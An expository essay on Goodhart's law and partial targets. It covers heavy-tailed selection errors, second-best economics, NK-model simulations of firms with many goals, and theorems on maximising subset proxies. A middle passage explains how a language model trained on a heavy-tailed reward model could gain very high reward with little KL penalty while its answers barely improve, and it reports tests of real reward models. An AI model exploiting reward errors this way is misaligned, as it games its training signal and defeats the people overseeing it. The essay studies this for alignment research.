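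Another comment on the post cites the Weber–Fechner law, that the perceived strength of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its actual strength. The commenter suggests that this protects the brain from pursuing a few kinds of reward at the expense of the others. The table shows how this could work, since the compromise ranks first again after taking logarithms of the lognormal scores.

Third, even if the scores on the list were once normally distributed, other people may already have funded the projects that did well on both goals. A new funder would then find a frontier with its middle missing and mistakenly infer that popularity and effectiveness conflict.

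### Does having more goals favour focusing on a few?

The commenter who brought up the Weber–Fechner law calls the incentive to optimise some of the factors in one's values, instead of compromising among them, an "instrumental drive for monotely". The commenter thinks this incentive is one reason proxies break down under optimisation pressure. The commenter also claims that the inward curve grows in proportion to the number of roughly independent factors, but warns that they themselves "say a lot of wrong stuff".

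The claim fails when scores are normally distributed. With n independent goals, the best of 1,000 options has a total score of about 3.24√n, or 3.24/√n per goal. That is 2.29 with two goals, 1.62 with four and 0.32 with a hundred. The frontier between any two goals still bulges outward, however many others there are. By the same √(k/n) rule as for the website, choosing by one goal out of a hundred yields only 10 per cent of the best total, so adding goals weakens the case for focusing on one.

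Options that are very good at everything disappear as the number of goals grows. With two goals, about 25 options out of 1,000 score above 1 on both. With four, the expected number that score above 1 on all of them is less than one. It also gets harder to rule options out, because the expected number on the frontier rises from about 7.5 with two independent goals to 76 with four and 765 with ten. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026) studies how the number of options off the frontier changes as both the list and the number of goals grow. In some cases that number grows without limit even though the chance that any given option is on the frontier approaches 1. Somebody with ten goals therefore has to decide how much each one matters, because eliminating the clearly inferior options leaves most of the list.

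The claim holds up better in the example where each goal scores either 100 or 1. The winner usually scores 100 on one goal out of two, but on only five or six out of a hundred, so it scores low on a much larger share when there are many goals. But even here, choosing by only one goal sacrifices more of the possible gain over a random pick as the number of goals grows. It achieves about 92 per cent of that gain with two goals and only about 22 per cent with a hundred.

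Someone who knows all the scores never gains by leaving some out, since the option with the highest total is by definition at least as good as any other. But scoring goals can cost money, and heavy tails reduce the loss from leaving some out. In the two-goal, all-or-nothing case, the department does better not to read teaching statements if reading them would cost more than 8 per cent of the gain from choosing well.

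Thresholds can produce the same kind of all-or-nothing scores. The commenter mentions political candidates who try to please everyone and end up below each voter's threshold for support. Such a candidate might be everybody's second choice and get no votes, even if voters' opinions are normal.

### When an error absorbs the selection

The scores have been correct so far, but now suppose that each option's score is its true value V plus an error X. A committee that picks the highest score selects for both V and X, just as the department selected for two goals, although only V is wanted. If V and X are both normally distributed, the winner is usually above average in both. If X has much heavier tails than V, the winner is usually an option of ordinary value with a very large positive error.

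Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a precise version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent, and someone accepts only options with V + X above a threshold t. Suppose also that X is subexponential, which roughly means that when two draws of X have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Finally, suppose the tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Then, as t rises, the average true value of the accepted options approaches the average of all the options, which is what a random choice would give on average. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows that before this limit, a little selection raises the average true value, but further selection raises the error and brings the true value back down.

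By contrast, Kwa and his co-authors prove that if the tails of X are lighter than exponential, as with a normal error, and V has no upper limit, the average V among the accepted options grows without limit as t rises.

The same mathematics applies when X is a second goal that people care about rather than an error. If X has much heavier tails than V, choosing by the sum leaves V at its average, even though the score weights both goals correctly. This isn't a failure as long as overall value is the sum, but someone who looked only at V would think the score left V out.

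In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) suggest accepting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options when errors have heavy tails, where ρ is the correlation between the score and the true value. If ρ is 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, this means accepting about the top 48 per cent. If ρ is 0.99, it means accepting about the top 14 per cent. Safely picking only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

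For normal errors, the corresponding threshold is roughly e^(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² = 1/ρ² − 1. This is about 12 per cent for a correlation of 0.9 and one in 50 billion for a correlation of 0.99. Past that point, the true value keeps rising, but the score becomes less and less useful for identifying the best of the accepted options. The committee therefore can't judge how far to trust the top of the list from a correlation measured over the whole list.

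Kwa and his co-authors were mainly interested in language models. Developers often train these on a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. To limit the harm from the reward model's errors, they penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the KL divergence. This penalty is small if the change affects only very rare answers. Suppose the reward exceeds t with a probability of 1/t³. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds at least 1 to the average reward, but only about 0.013 to the KL divergence. With a standard normal reward, raising that probability to one in a thousand would add about 500 to the KL divergence. So if the error is heavy-tailed, a language model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty, while its answers barely improve.

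To see whether this happens in practice, they used two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score tens of thousands of texts. Some texts were made of random tokens (the word fragments that such models process) and others were written by a language model. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, though one set of random texts gave an ambiguous result. A search for texts with unusually high rewards found only small gains, from texts that the language model would almost never write. This suggests that the errors in these two models were light-tailed. But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and they warn that future reward models may have heavier tails.

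Even when the error is light-tailed, strict selection can fail if the error depends on the true value, V. Kwa and his co-authors give an example in which V is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every value of V. Yet as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to zero, because the highest scores go to mediocre options that are hard to judge. A grant committee that can recognise excellent and terrible proposals but has trouble with ordinary ones would have this problem. Such dependence may also explain why Gao and colleagues had earlier found that answer quality fell under strong optimisation, although the reward models that Kwa and his co-authors tested looked light-tailed.

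When errors depend on true value, selecting the highest-scoring option can also be worse than choosing at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case where true value is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mostly when true value is low. In one version, options that score above 10 have an average true value of about 0.1, and those that score above 100 average about 0.01. In this family of examples, true value falls faster when tails are lighter, the reverse of what happens with independent errors.

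A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* doubts that the independent case describes the problems people worry about. People choose a proxy because it works in familiar circumstances, and strong optimisation leads to unfamiliar ones. A smiling face is normally good evidence of a happy person, but it would be weak evidence in a world with more models of human faces than humans. The reviewer doesn't expect errors of this kind to behave like independent noise.

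## Goals that interact: when a partial improvement hurts and when a partial target helps

Hiring someone who publishes a lot doesn't make her teach any worse, and on a smooth frontier each small step towards one goal gives up about as much of the others as the step before. But many changes help or harm depending on what else is already in place, and many affect several goals at once. Two well-known results about such cases seem to conflict. Economists have shown that correcting one fault can make things worse if another remains. Organisation theorists have found in simulations that looking at only one goal can raise the average across all goals by more than trying to protect every goal.

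### Curing a monopoly and leaving the pollution

Suppose a firm is the only seller of a product. It can sell Q units at a price of 10 − Q. Each unit costs 2 to make and does 4 worth of harm to the neighbours of its factory. The firm's profit is (8 − Q) × Q, which is highest at 4 units and a price of 6. Buyers value those 4 units at 8 more in total than they pay, the firm earns 16, and the neighbours lose 16. Total welfare is therefore 8.

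A competition authority then lets in rivals, and the price falls to the production cost of 2. Buyers now take 8 units and gain 32, but the profit disappears and the neighbours lose 32, so total welfare is zero. An environmental regulator who taxes the monopolist 4 per unit but leaves the monopoly in place also lowers welfare.

| Policy | Units sold | Buyers' gain | Profit | Tax revenue | Harm | Total welfare |
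|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Competition only | 8 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Pollution tax only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Both | 4 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 8 |

The monopolist's mark-up of 4 happened to equal the harm per unit, so buyers were already paying the full cost of the product, although the mark-up came from market power and not from a charge for pollution. If the harm is smaller, competition alone can help. With a harm of h per unit, welfare is 24 − 4h under monopoly and 32 − 8h under competition, so letting in rivals raises welfare if h is below 2 and lowers it if h is above 2. The competition authority therefore can't tell whether its policy raises welfare without knowing how harmful the pollution is, and pollution is another agency's responsibility.

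### The theory of the second best

In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general result that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable, even where it is possible. According to the encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best*, the idea goes back at least to Vilfredo Pareto at the start of the twentieth century, and Paul Samuelson discussed it in 1947. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007), Lipsey recalls noticing that many economists, himself included, kept discovering the same thing in different contexts without seeing how general it was.

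Let u(x₁, …, xₙ) be overall value, and let g(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 be the limit on resources. At the best outcome, uᵢ = λgᵢ for every good i, where uᵢ is the value of a little more of that good, gᵢ is the resources it uses up, and λ is the value of a unit of resources. Now suppose a monopolist always charges k times cost, and nobody can stop this. That adds a second constraint, c(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0, and the conditions become uᵢ = λgᵢ + μcᵢ, where cᵢ is the effect of a little more of good i on the new constraint and μ measures how much that effect matters. The old rule generally still holds for good i only if cᵢ is zero. Otherwise the best policy departs from it, in a direction that depends on the interaction between good i and the monopolist's market.

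The theorem therefore applies only when there is a fault that nobody can remove and that fault is connected to the rest of the economy. Critics pointed out that it doesn't apply to a part of the economy that is completely separate from the fault. Lipsey accepts this but says he knows of few, if any, cases where someone has shown such separation empirically.

His own example is a small country that produces one good, X, and imports two others, Y and Z. The government can't change the tariff on Z but can choose the tariff on Y. The tariff on Z makes people buy too little Z and too much X. If Y is a substitute for both, a tariff on Y moves some buyers to Z, which is good, and some to X, which is bad. The best tariff on Y is therefore above zero but below the tariff on Z. If people use Y together with Z, as they use filters with coffee, the government should subsidise Y. If they use Y together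 with X, the tariff on Y should be higher than the one on Z.

Lipsey gives a formula for the case where people spend equal amounts on the three goods, apart from the effects of tariffs. Suppose Z has a tariff of 100 per cent. If Y has the same tariff, people are as well off as they would be with 94.5 per cent of their income under free trade. Abolishing Y's tariff raises this figure to 95.2 per cent, but cutting the tariff to 33 per cent raises the figure to 96.1 per cent, the best the government can do.

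A reform can fall short of the second-best optimum and still be an improvement. The theorem concerns the best setting of each policy, whereas a reformer usually wants to know whether a change would improve on the present situation. In the factory example with a harm of 1 per unit, competition yields welfare of 24, which is below the 24.5 that a slightly higher price would give but well above the monopoly's 20.

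The philosopher Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, asks whether Lipsey and Lancaster proved that getting as close as possible to an unattainable ideal is not the best option. The answer seems to depend on what "close" means. They did show that meeting more of the ideal's conditions need not bring us closer to it in value. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem beyond taxes and tariffs to the choice of abstract moral and political principles.

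### Is it an argument for doing nothing?

Real economies have many faults, and nobody knows all the connections between them, so the theorem can look like a reason to leave everything alone in case a reform backfires. Some critics have complained that it could justify almost any intervention, since an official can always name another fault that a new tariff might offset. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article in the Cato Journal, dismisses the theory as useful for blackboard demonstrations but not for analysing public issues.

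Lipsey agrees that nobody can calculate the second-best optimum for a whole economy. The obstacles he lists include firms that set their own prices, missing markets, ignorance and people's concern with what others have. But this isn't a reason for inaction, because the present set of policies isn't optimal either.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng offered a more general defence of piecemeal reform. According to Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, people have often quoted it to justify specific policies. Ng supposed that policymakers know the ideal rule is no longer exactly right but don't know which way to depart from it. Suppose the best setting is equally likely to be one unit above the rule or one unit below, and the loss is the square of the distance from the best setting. Keeping to the rule loses 1. Moving up one unit loses either 0 or 4, an average of 2, so it is better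 to keep to the rule.

This works because each further unit of error does more damage than the last. Lipsey replies that the damage doesn't always accelerate. In his tariff example, no finite tariff can reduce welfare to zero, so the loss curve must eventually flatten. Suppose the best setting is 3 units away in an unknown direction, and the losses at distances of 2, 3 and 4 units from it are 3, 5 and 6. A one-unit step then either gains 2 or loses 1, so it is worth taking on average. Ng's argument is therefore more convincing when the remaining faults are small.

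Economists have also proposed simpler rules, and Lipsey finds exceptions to most of them. For example, reducing the highest tariff is safe if the goods are substitutes, but it can do harm if people use them together. He also rejects the rule that two small distortions are better than one large one, claiming that a 50 per cent tariff on both imports is worse than a 100 per cent tariff on one and none on the other. By his own formula, however, the equal tariffs leave people with the equivalent of 98 per cent of their free-trade income, and the unequal ones leave them with 95 per cent. The rule fails in his example only when the equal tariffs exceed about 800 per cent.

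Another rule is that a small amount of a helpful policy is better than none. If a market has no distortion yet, introducing a small one does almost no harm there and brings a larger benefit in the market that is already distorted. When Z is taxed at 100 per cent and Y is untaxed, a 10 per cent tariff on Y raises the free-trade equivalent from 95.2 to 95.7 per cent. Lipsey objects that markets without distortion are hard to find.

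Reducing all the faults in the same proportion seems safer. In the factory example, if regulators halve the mark-up to 2 and impose a tax of 2 to cover half the harm, the price stays at 6 and welfare at 8. They can continue until both faults are gone, and welfare never falls. With other values of h, each step moves the price towards the best one. However, Lipsey notes that it is difficult to say what an equal reduction would be when the faults are as different as a tariff, a monopoly and a lack of information.

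He thinks piecemeal reform works best when the objective is narrower than everyone's welfare and people can roughly measure the side effects. For example, a government might look for the cheapest way to reduce an emission by a given amount. He also puts the burden of proof on those who want to depart from competition, which rules out most of the clever official's tariffs. In the factory example, somebody would have to estimate the harm from pollution before using it as a reason to keep the monopoly.

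### Rugged landscapes

Interactions cause another difficulty for people who improve things one step at a time. Suppose a department teaches by lectures and written exams, and this arrangement is worth 5. Replacing the lectures with small groups would lower the value to 3, because the written exam doesn't test what students learn there. Replacing only the written exams with oral ones would lower it to 4. Making both changes would raise it to 8. A department that tries one change at a time will reject each and stay at 5.

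Researchers picture this as a landscape. Each place is a combination of choices, its height is the value of that combination, and neighbouring places differ in one choice. The present arrangement is a *local peak* because it is higher than its neighbours but is not the highest place in the landscape. A landscape with many local peaks is *rugged*.

The NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study genes, generates landscapes like this at random. It works as follows.

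1. There are N decisions, each with two options, 0 and 1. With N = 24, there are about 16.8 million combinations.
2. Each decision contributes a random number between 0 and 1 to the total. This number depends on the option chosen and on the options chosen for K other decisions.
3. The height of a place is the average of the N contributions.

If K = 0, the decisions don't interact. Each has a better option whatever the others are, so there is only one peak. Someone who changes one decision at a time will reach it. As K increases, changing one decision also changes the contributions of others, and the number of local peaks grows. When K = 23, every change redraws all 24 contributions. A place is a peak if it is higher than its 24 neighbours. The chance of this is 1 in 25, so the landscape has about 670,000 peaks.

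### Why a long list of goals can freeze improvement

Michael Jensen argued that a manager told to maximise several things at once has no way to make a reasoned decision, but Marshall Meyer observed that firms commonly have fifty to sixty top-level measures. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009) quote both in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, and use the NK model to study what firms with many goals can do about this problem.

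The simulated firm had 24 decisions, divided equally among four departments, and between one and eight goals. Each decision affected every goal, and its effects on different goals were independent random numbers. The goals were therefore uncorrelated on average, though chance produced small correlations. In a "simple" firm, the decisions didn't interact. A "complex" firm had 120 links between decisions, or five per decision, with 90 of them between decisions in the same department.

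In each period the firm tried switching one decision, and kept the change only if it improved at least one goal and harmed none. Since every decision affects every goal, the change nearly always had to improve all of them. The researchers ran each experiment 250 times, for 250 periods each, and averaged the results. They measured performance as the average across all the goals, but the simulated managers couldn't use that average to decide.

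Firms began at about 0.5. The simple firm reached about 0.66 with one goal and about 0.58 with two. Complex firms did slightly better with one, two or four goals, which Ethiraj and Levinthal attribute to interactions moving the firm off low peaks. Neither kind of firm made any progress with eight goals.

A short calculation explains the simple firm's results. A change has a 1 in 2 chance of improving any one goal, so its chance of improving all G goals is 1 in 2ᴳ. When it does, it raises the decision's contribution to each goal by an average of 1/3. The firm should therefore end at 0.5 + 1/(3 × 2ᴳ), which gives 0.67 for one goal, 0.58 for two and 0.501 for eight. With eight goals, only 1 change in 256 is acceptable, and there is a 91 per cent chance that none of the 24 possible changes qualifies. The firm can therefore freeze even without a rugged landscape, as long as each decision affects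 many unrelated goals and a change must improve all of them to be accepted.

### One goal, divided goals and goals in turn

Ethiraj and Levinthal then tried three ways of giving managers less to consider in complex firms. In the first, the whole firm pursued a single goal chosen at random. In the second, each department had its own goal, or two goals if the firm had eight. In the third, the whole firm pursued one goal at a time and switched every 63 periods if it had four goals, or every 32 if it had eight. All three worked better than pursuing every goal at once, even though the researchers still judged the firm on all its goals.

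Targeting a single goal helps because the other goals are unrelated to it. They stay at their average while the target improves, as the neglected goals did in the department that hired from a list, so overall performance rises a little. The benefit shrinks as the firm ignores more goals. The three methods did about equally well with four goals, but with eight, dividing the goals among departments worked better because every goal then had somebody working on it.

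Dividing the goals among departments also spreads the gains. In a simple firm with four goals, pursuing one would raise it to 0.67 and leave the others at 0.5, while dividing them would raise all four to 0.54. The average is the same, but a firm that needs some of everything would prefer to divide them. This works less well when departments interact strongly, because each keeps disrupting the others' work.

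Richard Cyert and James March described taking goals in turn as one way that organisations cope with conflicting goals in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Ethiraj and Levinthal give the example of Komatsu, a Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment. Komatsu concentrated on quality in the early 1960s, costs from 1965 to 1970, international expansion in the 1970s, costs again late in that decade, and a wider range of products in the early 1980s.

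In the simulation, switching had a price. When the four-goal firm changed its target after 63 periods, overall performance fell sharply, because the new target led managers to undo choices that had served the old one. With eight goals, 32 periods were too few to make much progress before the next switch. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that complex firms shouldn't change goals rapidly. (Engineers can also change a machine's target over time, which raises its own problems.)

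Ethiraj and Levinthal also separated the runs by how the goals happened to be correlated. Pursuing a single goal worked best when the goals were positively correlated. When they were negatively correlated, pursuing one goal damaged the others, and taking goals in turn worked better. The polluting factory resembles the negative case, since every extra unit that competition brings to buyers does 4 worth of harm to the neighbours. A competition authority that ignores pollution makes it worse by succeeding, whereas the goals that the simulated manager ignores are as likely to gain as to lose.

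### How much depends on the veto

The results held when Ethiraj and Levinthal changed the number of decisions, departments, links and goals, and when firms occasionally changed a quarter of their decisions at once. But they acknowledge that much of their argument would fail if managers could combine all the effects of a decision into one number. The table shows how much this matters in a simple firm, using figures that come from the model's rules rather than from their simulation.

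| How managers judge a change | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals | 8 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It must harm no goal | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| It must improve one chosen goal | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| It must improve the average of all goals | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Managers with eight goals do better by looking at one than by giving all eight a veto, but those who can average the goals gain nearly three times as much as those who look at only one. The partial target helps here because it replaces the veto rule, which is a very bad way to use all eight goals.

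Ethiraj and Levinthal defend the veto with evidence that people are poor at combining different kinds of outcome. People keep separate mental budgets for food and entertainment, for example, though money can move freely between them. This shows that people combine goals imperfectly, but not that they reject every change that harms any goal. A manager who can't say exactly how much customer satisfaction is worth may still accept a tiny loss of it for a large saving. Ethiraj and Levinthal also cite research in which simple formulas outperform experts' judgement, which suggests another remedy would be to give managers a rough score that includes every goal.

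Contrary to Ethiraj and Levinthal, Durand and co-authors (2025) hold that firms do better when staff pursue all the objectives. Both views could be right about different firms. Staff who can discuss a conflict and agree on a compromise are closer to the last row of the table, while staff who need approval from the guardian of each goal are closer to the first.

How a firm is organised may decide which row it is in. In McCombs School of Business' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, a researcher who studies companies with both economic and social aims argues that firms handle multiple goals more easily when their staff often coordinate face to face or when they pay for performance, and less easily when they rely on information technology for coordination. The article recommends keeping the two aims together when one activity serves both, and separating them when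 they need different activities and skills. In the simulation, every decision affected every goal, so this advice would favour keeping the goals together, but Ethiraj and Levinthal found that dividing them helped. The difference may again depend on whether staff can weigh one goal against another.

As with the airlines, comparing different firms would not settle the question, because some are better run than others. A better test would randomly assign similar branches of one company to pursue one goal, several goals or the full set, and measure performance on every goal in each branch. Branches with the full set should adopt fewer changes and improve less overall if Ethiraj and Levinthal are right, but improve most if Durand and co-authors are right.

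The experiment could also give some of the full-set branches a simple scoring rule for trading one goal against another. If those branches then adopt more changes and overtake the single-goal branches, the veto was holding them back rather than the number of goals. The company would need to follow the branches long enough to see the effects on the neglected goals, since a single-goal branch could look successful for a year while its customers were deciding to leave.

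## Why pushing a partial target to the limit empties the other goals

The simulated managers who pursued one goal left the others at their average, because each decision was as likely to help an ignored goal as to harm it. But if the goals draw on the same budget, anything used for the ignored goals could have gone to the target instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved two theorems about what happens when someone pushes a partial target as high as it can go. They had in mind a person who builds a powerful robot but can't list everything she cares about, so she gives it an objective that mentions only some of her goals. The mathematics applies equally to a head of department who counts publications.

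### The model

The proxy is a subset proxy, and the model makes three further assumptions.

- Overall value rises if any goal rises while the others stay the same, and the proxy rises with each goal that it includes.
- Every outcome has a cost, which rises if any goal rises while the others stay the same. An outcome is *affordable* if its cost is within the budget, and feasible if it also has no goal below its lower bound.
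- The optimiser moves gradually through feasible outcomes, and its proxy score approaches the highest feasible score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that cost, value and proxy are all continuous, so a small enough change in the goals has only a small effect on any of them. They otherwise treat the optimiser as a black box that can take any route. It neglects the other goals only because they don't affect its score.

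### Theorem 1: the neglected goals end at their lower bounds

The first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on an outcome, every neglected goal is at its lower bound there. A small swap is enough to prove this. Suppose a department targets papers and neglects teaching.

1. Assume the department has reached the highest possible proxy score while teaching is still above its lower bound.
2. Reduce teaching slightly. The score stays the same, because it doesn't depend on teaching, and the cost falls.
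3. The department now has a little budget to spare. Since cost changes gradually, it can produce slightly more papers without going over.
4. The score is now higher than in step 1, so the score in step 1 was not the highest possible.

In Neth's example, where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and x is the target, the outcome x = 4, y = 2 uses the whole budget. Reducing y by 0.1 allows x to rise by 0.024. This is a bad trade for anyone who values the two goals equally, but it raises the score, and similar trades remain available until y reaches zero.

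The proof doesn't involve overall value, so it also covers correlated proxies, such as the hours that office lights stay on. If keeping the lights on and doing good research compete for the same resources, maximising the first minimises the second, however closely the two were correlated before. Neth suggests this is one reason correlations disappear under optimisation pressure.

For the same reason, Theorem 1 alone can't show that anything has gone wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves remark that the final outcome "may not even be suboptimal". To conclude that a partial target ends badly, we need three premises:

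1. All the goals compete for one budget, so lowering a neglected goal always frees something for the target.
2. The optimiser continues until the target can go no higher.
3. It is bad for every neglected goal to be at its lower bound.

### Do all the goals compete for one budget?

A reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper complained that the assumptions about strict increase "are doing a lot of work". The reviewer restated Theorem 1 as roughly the claim that if moving in some direction always makes more of what you want available, you will move as far as possible in that direction. The theorem is hardly surprising when put this way, and the interesting question is whether neglecting a goal always frees resources.

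Pushing a partial target to the limit doesn't empty the other goals if the goals are strong complements. Suppose x is a department's output of papers, y is the health of its staff, and overall value is x + y. The resource constraint is x² + y² − xy ≤ 75, where the −xy term reduces resource use because healthy staff need less time for each paper.

| Outcome | Papers | Health | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
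| Health at zero, as many papers as possible | 8.66 | 0 | 8.66 |
| Papers at their maximum | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Best feasible outcome | 8.66 | 8.66 | 17.32 |

A department that cares only about papers protects its staff's health only as far as health helps it produce them. It stops reducing health at 5, because going lower would mean fewer papers. But it has no reason to go above 5, although both its staff and the department as a whole would be better off at 8.66.

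The department neglects health even when the interaction is weaker. When health is more than half the level of papers, improving it uses up more budget than it saves, so the department lets it fall. If the law required health to be at least 6, the department would keep it at exactly 6, as Theorem 1 implies.

The swap in the proof also isn't always possible. A department choosing from a list of applicants can't trade a little of one applicant's teaching ability for more papers, which is why the neglected goals stayed at their average in that case. Some goals also don't share a budget with the target.

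Another reviewer objected in 2020 that the model assumes an agent able to perform arbitrary tasks, whereas AI systems at the time performed specific, limited ones. A program that ranks articles can reduce the diversity of what people read, but it can't close a hospital. Only the goals a system can affect are at risk. The theorem still applies to those goals if we treat everything else as fixed, so the objection weakens as systems become able to do more.

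Neth adds that events outside the optimiser's control might keep neglected goals from reaching their lower bounds, but he thinks it unwise to count on that. A university might hire an excellent teacher for reasons unrelated to the publication count, but it might just as well lose one.

### Does the push have to go all the way?

Theorem 1 concerns only the end of the process. In Neth's example, suppose a department starts at (3, 3), where overall value is 6, and raises x without changing y for as long as it can. Value rises to 6.58 when x reaches 3.58. After that, the department has to lower y to raise x further, and value falls back to 6 when x reaches 4, then to 4.25 when x reaches its maximum of 4.25. The department would therefore end with more value than it started with if it stopped anywhere in the first four fifths of the increase in x.

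However, this assumes that the department uses up its slack before it takes anything from y, which the model doesn't require. An optimiser could empty y on the first day in return for a tiny gain in x, and its score would still rise. Neth concedes that nobody can derive how fast the damage comes without further assumptions about the route the optimiser takes.

People often stop pursuing a target early because they tire of it or notice its effects. Neth expects proxy failure to be more likely with AI systems because developers often train them under heavy optimisation pressure.

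Optimising a proxy to a limited degree can be better than not optimising it at all, even when full optimisation might be disastrous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an agent that optimises a proxy with one that acts without any information about its surroundings or what people want. They prove, under mild conditions, that however little information the designer can convey, the first agent does better on average for some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation pressure. They call this result "Goldilocks' Law".

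The argument therefore depends on the second premise. If the push might stop partway, we need to know the route and the stopping point before we can tell whether the target did harm.

### Compactness and the second theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem is meant to show when emptying the neglected goals is bad. It relies on a condition that mathematicians call compactness. To see what this involves, choose any level of overall value, u, and collect all the affordable outcomes worth at least u, ignoring the lower bounds. The condition is that this collection has a limited extent, whatever u is. If you keep moving in any direction, you eventually run out of budget or fall below u. (A compact set must also include its own edges, but this one does so automatically because cost and value are continuous.)

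Neth's example meets the condition. Neither x nor y can exceed 4.32, since 2^4.32 is about 20. If their sum must be at least 4, neither can be below −0.32, so the collection is confined to a small region.

The compactness condition fails in the earlier example where the budget is x + y ≤ 20 and overall value is x + 2y. From any outcome within the budget, we can keep lowering x by 2 and raising y by 1 forever, because each step reduces x + y and leaves overall value unchanged. In this example, targeting y does no harm however low x can go, but targeting x can still do unlimited harm, so the failure of compactness doesn't make every partial target safe.

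Theorem 2 states that if compactness holds, maximising any partial proxy eventually takes overall value to any given level u or lower, provided that at least one neglected goal can fall far enough. How far it must be able to fall can depend on the proxy, the goal and u. If compactness fails, an optimiser can push at least one partial proxy to its limit while overall value keeps returning to some fixed level.

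The main half of the proof reuses the swap from Theorem 1. It considers the set of all feasible outcomes that are worth at least u and keep the other goals above their bounds. Because this set is limited, one outcome in it has the highest proxy score. Lowering the neglected goal a little from there and raising a targeted one gives a feasible outcome with a higher score. This new outcome can't be in the set, so it must be worth less than u. If the neglected goal can fall that far, an optimiser that keeps raising its score must end up at outcomes worth less than u.

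In Neth's example, the depth for u = 4 is about −0.26. The table shows the results of maximising x under different lower bounds on y.

| Lower bound of y | x at its maximum | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Lowering the bound from −5 to −100 reduces overall value by 95 units and adds practically nothing to x, but the optimiser still makes this trade.

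Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that guarantee compactness. Each goal must contribute separately to cost and to value. According to a summary in the Alignment Newsletter, this means that the cost of raising one goal, and the value gained by doing so, must not depend on the levels of the others, which excludes complements. The returns from spending more on any one goal must also diminish towards zero, and the cost of raising a goal must never approach zero. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since compactness still holds in Neth's example, where raising y costs almost nothing when y is far below zero.

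### Neth's two objections

Neth thinks compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the harm in Theorem 2 depends on a lower bound that may not be low enough. In his example, maximising x ends at the corner (4.25, 0), which is worse than (3, 3) but slightly better than (2, 2). A department that starts at (2, 2) escapes a loss only because y can't fall below zero.

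Sometimes the lower bound prevents any loss at all. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, overall value is x + 2y, and y is the target. Compactness holds, but raising x reduces the possible y so much that the best feasible outcome has x = 0. Maximising y therefore also maximises overall value, which is 7.17 at (0, 3.58).

The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes every value function that is bounded below. If u is a lower bound, every feasible outcome is worth at least u. The attributes of feasible outcomes can be arbitrarily low, so the set of feasible outcomes worth at least u is unbounded and therefore not compact.

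This is hard to accept, because partial targets can do damage even if the worst possible result is only worthless research. Neth shows this by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which keeps overall value between 0 and 1 and ranks all outcomes as before. Maximising x from (3, 3) still ends at the same corner and still lowers value, from 0.9975 to 0.9859. Compactness now fails, even though the choice is the same.

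Under Theorem 2, overall value falls without limit, so the theorem can't hold if value has a floor. But someone worried about a publication target only needs to show that it would leave the department worse off than it was or could have been, not that it could do unlimited harm.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth's *Minimal Balance* condition holds if every feasible outcome with the highest overall value has at least one neglected goal above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy puts all the neglected goals at their lower bounds. If Minimal Balance holds, the result therefore has less overall value than the best feasible outcome.

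He compares the goals to people bargaining over a fixed sum, where the proxy represents only some of them. A fair bargain would not leave the unrepresented people with nothing. The comparison is only suggestive, since some goals may deserve nothing when resources are short, like x in the example where it required too many resources.

*Actual Balance* holds if some neglected goal starts above its lower bound and every feasible outcome with that goal at its lower bound is worse than the starting point. Together with Theorem 1, this means that maximising the proxy leaves things worse than they were at the start. Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance, because the best outcome is at least as good as the starting point and so can't have that goal at its lower bound.

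| Example | Compactness | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance | Result of maximising the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, value x + y, x targeted, start (3, 3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worse than the start |
| The same, start (2, 2) | Yes | Yes | No | Better than the start but not the best |
| Start (3, 3), with value squeezed between 0 and 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Worse than the start |
| 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, value x + 2y, y targeted | Yes | No | No | The best feasible outcome |

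The Balance conditions give the right answer in every row, whereas compactness holds in the row with no loss and fails in a row with a clear loss.

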